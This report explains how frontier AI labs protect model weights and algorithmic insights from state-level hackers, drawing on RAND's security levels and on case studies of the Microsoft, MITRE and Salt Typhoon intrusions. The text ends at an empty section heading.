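# Computer security in 2024 and the protection of AI labs against state-level attackers

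## What is being protected, from whom, and how companies usually defend themselves

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from theft, damage and unauthorised use. Most organisations defend against criminals, who want money and tend to move on when a target proves difficult. Some also face state-level attackers, which are hacking operations that a government runs or backs. These have money, staff and time that criminals rarely have. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, have to plan for both. A thief would most want to steal a set of files called the model weights from them.

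Heavy spending on security does not guarantee safety. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested a great deal in defence, including American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with its weights in layer after layer, and predicts the text that comes next. Training adjusts the weights, many billions of them in a large model, until the predictions are good. The weights therefore contain the results of everything the developer paid for, including computing, data and improvements in method. RAND cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 would have taken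 a single graphics processor thousands of years. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief who copies the files pays none of this, but does need computers to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout that determines how the weights fit together, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the files. One copy is enough, because it works as the original does and the owner cannot recall it. Some safeguards, such as the monitoring of customers' requests, run on the owner's servers, so a stolen copy lacks them. Other safeguards are copied with the files, but further training can weaken them.

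Frontier labs also hold algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, argues that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight gives the thief a better way of building models. The insight can improve several generations of models, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

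Weights are easier to guard than insights, partly because they are so large. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and sending one terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, which gives the defender a chance to notice the transfer. An insight, however, may fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

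Researchers and engineers have to know how a model works to improve it, so that knowledge ends up in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. By contrast, hardly anyone has to read the weights themselves. Customers send text and get text back, and most employees can work in a similar way, so a company can put the weights behind a narrow interface, meaning a program that answers queries but has no command for copying the file.

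These advantages have limits. Customers expect a commercial model to answer at any hour, so some copies have to run on machines with a path to the internet. If there is a spare copy on a less guarded machine, an attacker can steal that one and avoid the main copy's protection. Whoever gets the weights can also learn some of the insights from them.

### Five levels of attacker and of defence

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The level applies to each operation rather than to the organisation behind it, so the same state can run a standard operation against one target and a top-priority operation against another. The budgets in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

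| Level | People, time and budget | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee |
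| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, one year, $10 million | A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | One of the few operations that the most capable states put first |

States have a greater advantage over criminals than the difference in their budgets suggests. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 already have infrastructure, legal cover at home and the ability to intercept communications. RAND therefore warns against judging a defence by what it would cost to break. An estimate might put the cost of a working attack on the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that routinely develops such tools can use one against many targets at little extra cost.

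Defences have a matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each level is defined by the attacker of the same number. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, with measures such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. An SL2 system can likely stop most professional but opportunistic attempts, with measures such as guarded data centres. SL3 is meant for criminal syndicates and insiders, and adds a programme for spotting disloyal or compromised staff. An SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, for example by having hardware limit how fast data can leave. SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that someone "could plausibly" claim stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It keeps stored weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND developed both scales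 with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

RAND (2024) estimates in its press release for the study that an amateur, at the bottom of the scale, has a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state, at the top, has a more than 80 per cent chance. These estimates assume a target with only the most basic, widely available security, and they refer to a single operation. Repeated attempts raise the odds, so an attack that works one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

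Public figures on how much states put into hacking are few and mostly old. RAND collects these:

- American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and had plans to place millions of "implants", physical or digital, according to documents that the Washington Post reported in 2013.
- The US Department of Defense budget for 2020 held at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and a further $2.6 billion for training. The source is an article of March 2019 in the defence publication C4ISRNET.
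- China has more than 175,000 hackers, by RAND's reading of testimony that the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, gave to Congress in April 2023.
- North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or around $400 million to $800 million, according to a BBC report of 2015 on the warnings of a defector.

The quality of these numbers varies. RAND writes that Wray "implied" the Chinese figure and that North Korea "allegedly" spends the amount given, and the article cited for the American budget describes a request. The numbers still give a sense of scale. One OC5 operation at the upper limit could cost more than North Korea's whole effort in a year, and the American budget could fund several such operations.

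### The ordinary corporate programme

Most large companies defend themselves with much the same measures, and RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2 describe them fairly well. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on these two levels, and many thought a good part of the measures was already common practice.

The first defense is patching. When a software maker finds a flaw, it publishes a fix, and the company has to install it on every affected machine before someone uses the flaw. Over the decade before the study, people reported almost 30,000 flaws in the most severe class, about eight a day, so staff have to choose which to fix first. Patching cannot stop attacks that use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows of it or has fixed it. A single unpatched machine can also let attackers in. The break-in at LastPass, a maker of password software, began on an employee's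 home computer, through a flaw for which a patch had existed for more than two years.

A second set of measures deals with credentials, which are anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key or token. With multifactor authentication, a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The strongest common form uses a small hardware key that checks the website's address before responding, so a forged login page gets nothing useful. Least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its owner's job requires, limits what a thief gains from any one account.

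Endpoint monitoring is software on laptops and servers that records which programs run and what they do, raises an alarm when their behavior looks malicious, and can disconnect the machine from the network. Logging keeps a record of logins, file access and changes to settings. Storing the logs in a separate place makes it harder for an intruder to erase the traces. Network separation divides the internal network so that a visitor's phone, an accountant's laptop and a server with source code cannot all reach each other. Many companies now go further with "zero trust", under which a machine doesn't get access just because it is inside the building.

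When these defences fail, companies turn to incident response. People on call work out what the intruder has reached, isolate the affected machines, replace stolen credentials and restore systems from backups. Companies at SL2 also train their staff, hire outsiders to test the defences and pay researchers who report flaws.

The programme is sensible against the attackers it is meant to stop. At SL2, it doesn't cover insider threats (risks from people with authorised access), which RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level.

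### The course of an intrusion

Suppose an attacker wants confidential documents from a company with such a programme and starts with its remote-access gateway. Like routers and firewalls, the gateway is a network edge device, meaning that it connects the internal network to the outside. It has to accept connections from strangers, so the attacker can probe it freely until they find a software flaw that lets them run commands on it.

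Patching prevents this when a fix exists and staff have installed it, but often there is no fix yet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of the Google-owned incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, seven days before the patch came out. Attackers can also get in without a software flaw, for example by calling the help desk and persuading staff to reset an employee's login, which gets them past multifactor authentication as well.

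The attacker then installs a backdoor, a hidden program that maintains access. Endpoint monitoring is meant to catch it, but gateways and routers typically cannot run the monitoring software. Kutscher describes backdoors on such devices that survive reboots and the usual clean-up.

From the gateway, the attacker can record passing traffic and read any unencrypted passwords. Encrypting the company's internal traffic prevents this. With one working credential, the attacker logs in to a server, searches it for credentials with wider rights, and repeats the process. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. Network separation and least privilege should limit it, and the logs should show when an account logs in to a machine it has not used before. However, an intruder with valid credentials looks much like an employee. Multifactor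 authentication gives limited protection at this stage because attackers also steal session tokens, small files showing that a user has already logged in. A server that accepts the token does not require the second factor again.

Finally, the attacker finds the documents and sends them out, perhaps in pieces and over an ordinary encrypted web connection. The last barrier is monitoring outgoing traffic. A few hundred megabytes of documents can go unnoticed in a normal day's traffic, while terabytes of weights are far more conspicuous. An egress limit exploits this difference by capping how much data can leave a protected system in a given time.

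If an alarm goes off at any point, the company begins incident response, and its success depends on the logs. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. Kutscher reports that intrusions using one family of backdoor went undiscovered for nearly 400 days. By then, a company with 90-day logs has no record of how the attacker got in.

### Breach figures for 2024 and 2025

Mandiant's report draws on the firm's investigations of break-ins, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. Google's count of zero-days covers flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition. The table compares the figures for 2024 and 2025.

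| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all cases | 11 days | 14 days |
| Victims who found the first evidence themselves | 43% | 52% |
| Commonest way in | Exploiting a software flaw | Exploiting a software flaw (32%) |
| Zero-days in use by attackers | 78 | 90 |
| Share of these in business software and equipment | 46% | 48% |
| Zero-days that Google attributes to China-linked spying groups | 5 | At least 10 |

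Dwell time is the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery. The overall median is a poor guide to how long spies go undetected, because criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom reveal themselves, which pulls the median down. In espionage cases alone, the median was 122 days in 2025, not far below the 146 days that Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, gives for all attackers in 2015. The overall median rose from 11 to 14 days, which Mandiant (2026) attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers, people who take remote jobs under false identities. This rise does not show that defences got worse, because the median will be longer in a year when investigators uncover more old intrusions.

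In 2024, 57 per cent of victims first learned of the break-in from someone else. In 2025, 48 per cent did. Briefly reports that an outside organisation told the victim in 34 per cent of the 2025 cases. In the remaining 14 per cent, the victim probably heard from the attackers, for instance through a ransom note.

Software flaws have been attackers' most common way in for six years running. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, came second in 2025 at 11 per cent, followed by earlier break-ins by another group at 10 per cent and stolen credentials at 9 per cent. Email phishing, which much staff training deals with, fell from 22 per cent in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025.

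Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days rise after publication as old cases come to light. Its report on 2024 counted 75 for that year and 98 for 2023, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025); the figures are now 78 and 100. The count of 90 for 2025 may well grow too. Google could attribute the exploitation of only 42 of those 90, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), and it attributed 18 of the 42 to companies that sell spyware or to their customers.

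All these statistics leave out undetected attacks. An intrusion that nobody has found has no recorded dwell time, and Mandiant sees only the cases that come to it. Charrier and colleagues count only detected and disclosed zero-days, and they say the 14 they found in edge devices are probably an undercount because most such devices lack monitoring. They think browser hardening is working, but add that recorded attacks on browsers may have fallen partly because attackers hide better.

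The gap is widest for the attackers who matter most to a frontier lab. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected cases would therefore understate the danger. RAND instead based its ratings of OC4 and OC5 largely on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about these two categories than about the lower three.

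## Microsoft: two state intrusions in one year

The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud by a Chinese group in 2023 is one of the few publicly known state intrusions with a full account. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) draws on interviews with 20 organisations, including Microsoft. The Board was an American advisory body of government officials and private-sector experts that studied major incidents. While the Board was reviewing the theft, a Russian intelligence service also broke into Microsoft, which described that intrusion in a series of posts.

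### How an old key gave access to government email

The Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, has been active since about 2000. The Board links it to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA. The group knows authentication systems unusually well.

When someone logs in to Outlook, Microsoft's identity service checks the password and any second factor, then issues a token containing the user's name as proof of the login. The service signs the token with a secret number called a signing key. Any server can check the signature, but nobody can produce it without the key. From then on, the mail server checks only the token and its signature. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore create a valid token in any user's name without a password or second factor.

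Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail addresses. Providers are supposed to replace ("rotate") signing keys regularly so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts, but staff still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, in an identity system more than 20 years old. Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether that year after a large cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for ageing keys, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

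The stolen consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own keys. At customers' request, it provided a single address where their software could look up the valid keys of both systems. However, it did not properly update the code libraries that applications use to check tokens, so some applications, including business email, accepted a token signed with either kind of key. This flaw let Storm-0558 use the stolen key to read essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations.

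### What the group took, and how the State Department noticed

The group used this access sparingly, and Microsoft believes it did so to lower the risk of discovery. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts worldwide. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken travelled to Beijing. The key would also have worked for other Microsoft cloud applications, though Microsoft says it found no such use in its logs.

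The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The team had written its own rules for spotting unusual access to mailboxes, based on three years of experience with such cases. One rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", used a log that records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox. The team knew which applications normally accessed which mailboxes and set the rule to raise an alert when the pattern changed. On 15 June 2023 analysts noticed anomalies, and the next day the rule produced several alerts. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have looked normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft that day. The team eventually found 13 compromised State Department accounts.

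The log was part of a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft could switch the logging on for them after the discovery, but it could not supply earlier records. The Commerce Department first heard from Microsoft on 23 June that the attackers had taken data two days earlier. Logs that Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June. British investigators spent their first two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, because Microsoft initially suspected that the attackers were stealing tokens from those devices. Some victims took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon thought the message asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link.

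### The unexplained theft of the key

On 26 June Microsoft realised that the tokens had not come from its identity system. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months later, when the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

Microsoft had meanwhile published an explanation, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), on 6 September. According to the post, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a copy of the failed program's memory, which contained the key by mistake. The post said that staff then moved the dump to the ordinary corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account. Soon after publishing it, Microsoft realised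 that it had never found a dump with the key in it. It told the Board so in November but corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that the explanation had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of one of the company's engineers. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials. The group captured a token from the device, used it to log in as the engineer, and searched internal documents between April and August 2021 for information about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence of a connection.

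A company that does not know how a thief took a key cannot be sure that it has fixed the weakness, or that the thief took only one key. The Board considered it unresolved whether the thief had taken others.

### Midnight Blizzard

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. The group got into Microsoft in late November 2023 by guessing a password. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes the method as a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. In this case, the group chose a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on each to avoid triggering a lockout. It also sent its traffic through home internet connections, so the attempts looked like those of ordinary users and blocking by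 IP address was useless.

One of the guesses worked on an old test account without multifactor authentication. The account belonged to a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that no live service depended on, but the attackers found an old test application there that had wide access to Microsoft's corporate systems. An application here is a program with its own identity and permissions, like a scheduling tool that is allowed to read calendars. The group created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allowed access to mailboxes. Such applications keep working even if the defender shuts out the account that created them.

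Midnight Blizzard read the email of senior leaders and staff in the security and legal departments, and took some messages and attachments. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself. SC Media, a trade publication, notes that on 12 December 2023 Microsoft warned others about criminals who abused applications in this way. By then Midnight Blizzard had been inside Microsoft's systems for about two weeks. Microsoft's security team found the intrusion on 12 January 2024 by combining records of mailbox access with its knowledge of the group's habits. This was about seven weeks after the intrusion began, which is quick for an espionage case.

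In its first notice, on 19 January, Microsoft (2024) wrote that it had no evidence of access to customer environments, source code or AI systems. In its March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use secrets, such as passwords, that it had found in emails between customers and Microsoft. In February it had increased its password spraying as much as tenfold. Microsoft still had no evidence that the attackers had compromised systems serving customers.

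The stolen mail included correspondence with American government agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, responded with an emergency directive that it made public on 11 April (CISA, 2024). The directive, *ED 24-02*, calls the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk". Agencies whose credentials were in the emails had to replace those credentials at once and check their logs for misuse by 30 April. All affected agencies had to work out what else the attackers had read. CISA has since closed the directive because agencies had met its objectives (Arghire, 2026, *CISA closes 10 emergency directives as vulnerability catalog takes over*).

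### What ordinary good practice would have prevented

The Board called the 2023 intrusion preventable. Both intrusions were, but the second more clearly so. The table lists the known weaknesses alongside the usual remedies.

| Weakness | Ordinary remedy | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test account with only a password | Multifactor authentication on every account | The guessed password would not have been enough |
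| Test application with wide access to corporate systems | Least privilege, removal of unused applications | The attackers would have stayed in the test area |
| Secrets sent by email | A secure store for sharing secrets | Fewer follow-up attacks |
| Signing key from 2016 still valid | Regular rotation | The stolen key would have been useless by 2023 |
| Business email accepted a consumer key | Tests that applications reject the wrong kind of key | Only consumer accounts would have been at risk |
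| Compromised device from an acquired company | A check before it joins the network | No intrusion by this route in 2021; the effect on the key is unknown |

A lone professional hacker could have gotten in the same way the Russian state hackers did, by guessing the password of an old account. The account lacked multifactor authentication, which belongs to the lowest of RAND's five security levels. It dated from before Microsoft's current policies, which the company says would require multifactor authentication on any such account set up today.

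The Chinese case is harder to assess because nobody knows how the group obtained the 2016 key. Rotation would have made that key useless, but the group might have been able to steal a newer one in the same way. Frequent rotation would at least have forced it to steal a new key each time. Preventing the forgery altogether requires measures that most companies lack. After Operation Aurora, for instance, Google changed its systems to rely as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry there, so it fails even if its signature is valid. Amazon's cloud uses keys that sign one specific request, so a thief cannot reuse the signature for another. The Board lists eight such mechanisms and says that at least one large cloud provider uses each of them. The descriptions of Google's and Amazon's systems come from those companies' own briefings.

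Customers had even less chance of preventing the forgery, because it exploited Microsoft's key and software. The State Department could only detect it. Ordinary practice would have closed the routes that both groups took, but they would then have looked for others. When Microsoft invalidated the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to regain access to the same mailboxes.

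### The Board's judgement and Microsoft's reforms

The Board found Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul. It thought each failing might be understandable on its own, but that together they suggested Microsoft had put too little weight on security investment and risk management. When Microsoft stopped rotating keys after an outage, for example, it protected the reliability of its service at the expense of security. The Board also objected to Microsoft's delay in correcting its September post, which customers had relied on to judge their own risk. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material".

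The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a reform plan with dates and hold managers to it. It suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements. It also recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for the logs customers need to detect an intrusion. Microsoft had already opened the mailbox log to more customers.

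Microsoft's main response is the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme that Microsoft (2023) announced on 2 November 2023, a few weeks before Midnight Blizzard got in and before the Board reported. By April 2025 the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to it, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Joyce (2024), who had sat on the Board, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with "significant effort" to replace outdated technology. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, by Thurrott, a site that covers Microsoft, rejects the claim that this is the largest security project in history. The site notes that Microsoft kept developing its main products, whereas it had halted that work for a security drive in 2002.

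Several of the reforms address the weaknesses in these two cases directly. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which gives figures from November 2025, reports that:

- about 95 per cent of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts now use confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read;
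- a standard library checks more than 94 per cent of the tokens for business accounts within Microsoft;
- staff removed a further 560,000 unused or old tenants and 83,000 applications;
- the programme to reduce excessive application permissions was 78 per cent complete.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant multifactor authentication covers 99.97 per cent of user-device pairs and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications. The company's latest progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The previous report had 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, so if that number has not changed, the other ten are further behind.

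All these figures come from Microsoft, and high percentages are less reassuring against an attacker who needs only one opening. Coverage of 99.97 per cent leaves 300 of every million user-device pairs unprotected. A forgotten account may not be counted, so the removal of old tenants and applications is arguably the more important result. The Board cannot check Microsoft's progress because in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board's, who were then investigating the intrusions into American telephone companies.

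In July 2025, Microsoft reported that two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, were exploiting flaws in SharePoint Server, the version of its document-sharing software that customers run on their own machines. Microsoft's first patches that month were incomplete, and attackers got around them. The attackers also copied cryptographic keys from the servers, so customers had to replace the keys as well as install the new patches. The cloud version was not affected. The episode is evidence of weaknesses in Microsoft's older products and its patches, but it is little evidence about the repairs to its own identity systems. No second theft of a Microsoft signing key is known, but that is weak evidence that the repairs work, because Microsoft did not notice the first theft until a customer contacted it.

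### Whether an AI company could do better

The two intrusions mostly show that Microsoft had not taken security measures it was able to take. By the Board's account, its competitors had already taken some of them. The intrusions therefore do not support the conclusion that an AI company could not keep such attackers out.

An AI company's task is in some ways easier than Microsoft's. Microsoft serves more than a billion customers, runs an identity system designed more than 20 years ago, and buys companies whose computers may already be compromised. It has since removed hundreds of thousands of tenants, which suggests how much its staff had lost track of. A younger company has fewer old systems to keep track of. It can also concentrate on protecting one asset that few people need to touch, whereas email has to be available to every employee on every device. Neither intrusion is known to have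 involved moving terabytes of data out of an isolated system, as stealing weights from a well-protected lab would. But the Russian group did reach source code. The intrusions are therefore more worrying for algorithmic insights than for weights, because those insights are kept in source code repositories and employees' email.

Microsoft does have money and expertise that few companies can match. Its analysts had followed Midnight Blizzard for years and recognised its habits in the logs. The State Department's team had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. A company without such people might have missed both intrusions. iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, another large technology company, also disclosed a breach of its cloud email in the same month.

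The inference holds up best on priorities. Microsoft knew how to rotate keys but stopped because doing so had disrupted its service. AI companies are competing to release models quickly and keep them running at all hours, so they will often face the same choice between security and service, and they have less experience of the consequences of choosing wrongly. Many also depend on large cloud providers, and as the State Department found, a customer can lose its data through a supplier's mistake that it cannot correct.

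## Attacks through network equipment: MITRE and the American telephone companies

Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by guessing a password. Other state attackers start with network edge devices, such as gateways and routers. In the winter of 2023–24, a Chinese group broke in this way to a research network of MITRE, an American non-profit that works for the government. In autumn 2024 the public learned that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of the largest American telephone companies.

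### Why edge devices suit state attackers

Attackers can probe edge devices from the internet, and most of these devices lack endpoint monitoring, so an intruder who takes one over works largely unobserved. Staff tend to patch them late, partly because restarting a gateway or a backbone router disconnects everyone using it. The devices also handle credentials, since remote employees log in through the gateway and a router's settings often contain its administrators' passwords.

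Flaws in these devices can stay useful to attackers for years. The US National Security Agency issued the advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) with other American agencies and partners from 12 other countries. It lists flaws that Chinese state hackers have used on edge devices, including one in Cisco's router software that dates from 2018. The agencies also warn that attackers may target a device only for its trusted connection to another network, even if its owner is of no interest to them. The attackers often target large numbers of exposed devices at once and may return to individual ones later.

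A single flaw in a popular product can therefore let attackers into many organisations. According to MITRE (2024), attacks on one brand of gateway in January 2024 compromised more than 1,700 organisations.

### The breach of MITRE's research network

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which security teams use to describe intrusions. MITRE said it had gone 15 years without a major incident, according to MSSP Alert's *MITRE Cyber Strike Offers Lessons on Response Remediation*. The attackers entered NERVE, an unclassified network where MITRE and its partners do research and build prototypes.

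Remote users reached NERVE through Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access gateway. The attackers combined two flaws in it, both zero-days at the time. The first let an outsider skip the login, and the second let them run commands on the device. MITRE at first dated the attackers' reconnaissance to January 2024. The Hacker News' *MITRE Network Intrusion* (2024) reports that MITRE's later analysis put the earliest signs of compromise in late December 2023, when the attackers planted a web shell on the gateway. A web shell is a small hidden page that accepts commands, and the attackers put this one inside a legitimate file of Ivanti's software.

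NERVE required multifactor authentication. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024), the last of MITRE's three technical posts on the case, describes how the attackers got past it by taking over the sessions of users who had already logged in.

The attackers moved from the gateway to the system that ran NERVE's virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run dozens of them under a program called a hypervisor. Staff manage the hypervisors from a central console, where someone with administrator rights can control every virtual machine on the server without logging in to any of them. The attackers had compromised an administrator's account, and by 5 January they were using it to manipulate virtual machines and download files. On 7 January they installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and another web shell.

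### The hidden machines

The attackers then created their own virtual machines. SC Media's *MITRE shares lessons on VMware rogue VMs used in its own cyberattack* explains that they worked directly on the hypervisor through a default service account. This bypassed the console that staff use to create machines, so the attackers' machines never entered its inventory. Some of the hypervisor's own command-line tools also missed them. The attackers changed a startup script so that the hidden machines would come back after a restart.

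Each hidden machine had one connection to the internet, through which the attackers sent commands, and another to the networks that NERVE's administrators used. The machines let the attackers bypass any separation MITRE had set up between the internet and those networks.

Crumpton and Clancy describe a simple way to find such machines. Defenders compare the management software's list of machines with a list of running machines taken directly from the hypervisor, and investigate any that appear only in the second list. MITRE published a program that does this. VMware, which makes the virtualisation software, told MITRE that the best protection against the altered startup script is secure boot, a setting that checks the integrity of the startup process.

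### What MITRE did well and what it missed

MITRE's announcement of 19 April 2024 doesn't say when the intrusion was discovered. *From a Rural Texas ICS to MITRE, Hackers Unleash Aggressive Strikes*, a commentary by the consultancy ABI Research, puts the discovery in that month, more than three months after the attackers got in. A delay of that length is only slightly shorter than the 122-day median that Mandiant found for espionage cases in 2025.

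On 19 January, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with the Ivanti flaws, in what CyberMaterial (2024) calls its first emergency directive of the year. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, says that MITRE took every action the manufacturer and the government recommended, but that these were "clearly not enough". They fell short because the attackers had already controlled the virtual machines for two weeks when the directive was issued. Repairing the gateway closed the way in but left the attackers with their hidden machines and stolen credentials.

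MITRE handled the breach better once it had discovered it. It took NERVE offline, brought in outside investigators, told the authorities and the affected parties, and published enough detail for others to search their own networks. It found no sign that the attackers had reached its main corporate network or its partners' systems. The attackers did take data from NERVE, and in April MITRE was still working out which data. MITRE has since closed its internal investigation and attributes the breach to a Chinese state adversary.

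Jason Providakes, MITRE's chief executive, concluded that "no organization is immune". A victim has an obvious interest in saying so, though the other 1,700 victims lend the claim some support. It applies better to the break-in than to the three months that followed, because MITRE could not have patched an unknown flaw but could have noticed unfamiliar virtual machines on its own servers. Its own catalogue has an entry for hiding activity in a virtual machine, and Crumpton and Clancy file the case under it. MITRE had the expertise to catch this but did not routinely check this part of its network.

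Clancy asks for four changes. Manufacturers should make products that are secure as delivered, and they should list the components in each piece of software so that buyers can see which flaws they inherit. Organisations should divide their networks into small segments that do not trust one another, and they should deliberately engage intruders as a routine part of defence. Segmentation would have made the most difference inside NERVE, because it could have stopped an intruder with a session on the gateway from reaching the systems that manage the virtual machines.

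### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's best-known name for a group of Chinese state hackers that breaks into telephone and internet companies. The NSA and its partners trace the activity to at least 2021 and link it to three Chinese companies that supply the country's military and Ministry of State Security.

American officials have said the hackers targeted nine telecom companies in the 2024 campaign, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream, and reports hundreds of compromised companies, which is presumably the count for the whole campaign. The group has hit organisations in more than 80 countries, according to an FBI notice cited in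 ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

The hackers stole a large number of call records, which show who phoned whom and when. They also obtained audio of some calls. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, said that they had recorded conversations of "very senior" American political figures. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the hackers had also copied information subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders, which suggests that they reached the systems carriers maintain for lawful wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service that can read such requests may learn which of its own people are under surveillance.

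Intercepted calls also matter to an AI company that has never been breached itself, because its employees may discuss algorithmic insights over a telephone network the company does not control.

The group also targeted government bodies. It spent almost a year inside the networks of state National Guard forces before the intrusion came to light in 2025. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had compromised email accounts of congressional staff, including those working for the House committee on China. The newspaper's source could not say whether the hackers had fully accessed the messages.

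### Known flaws and weak passwords

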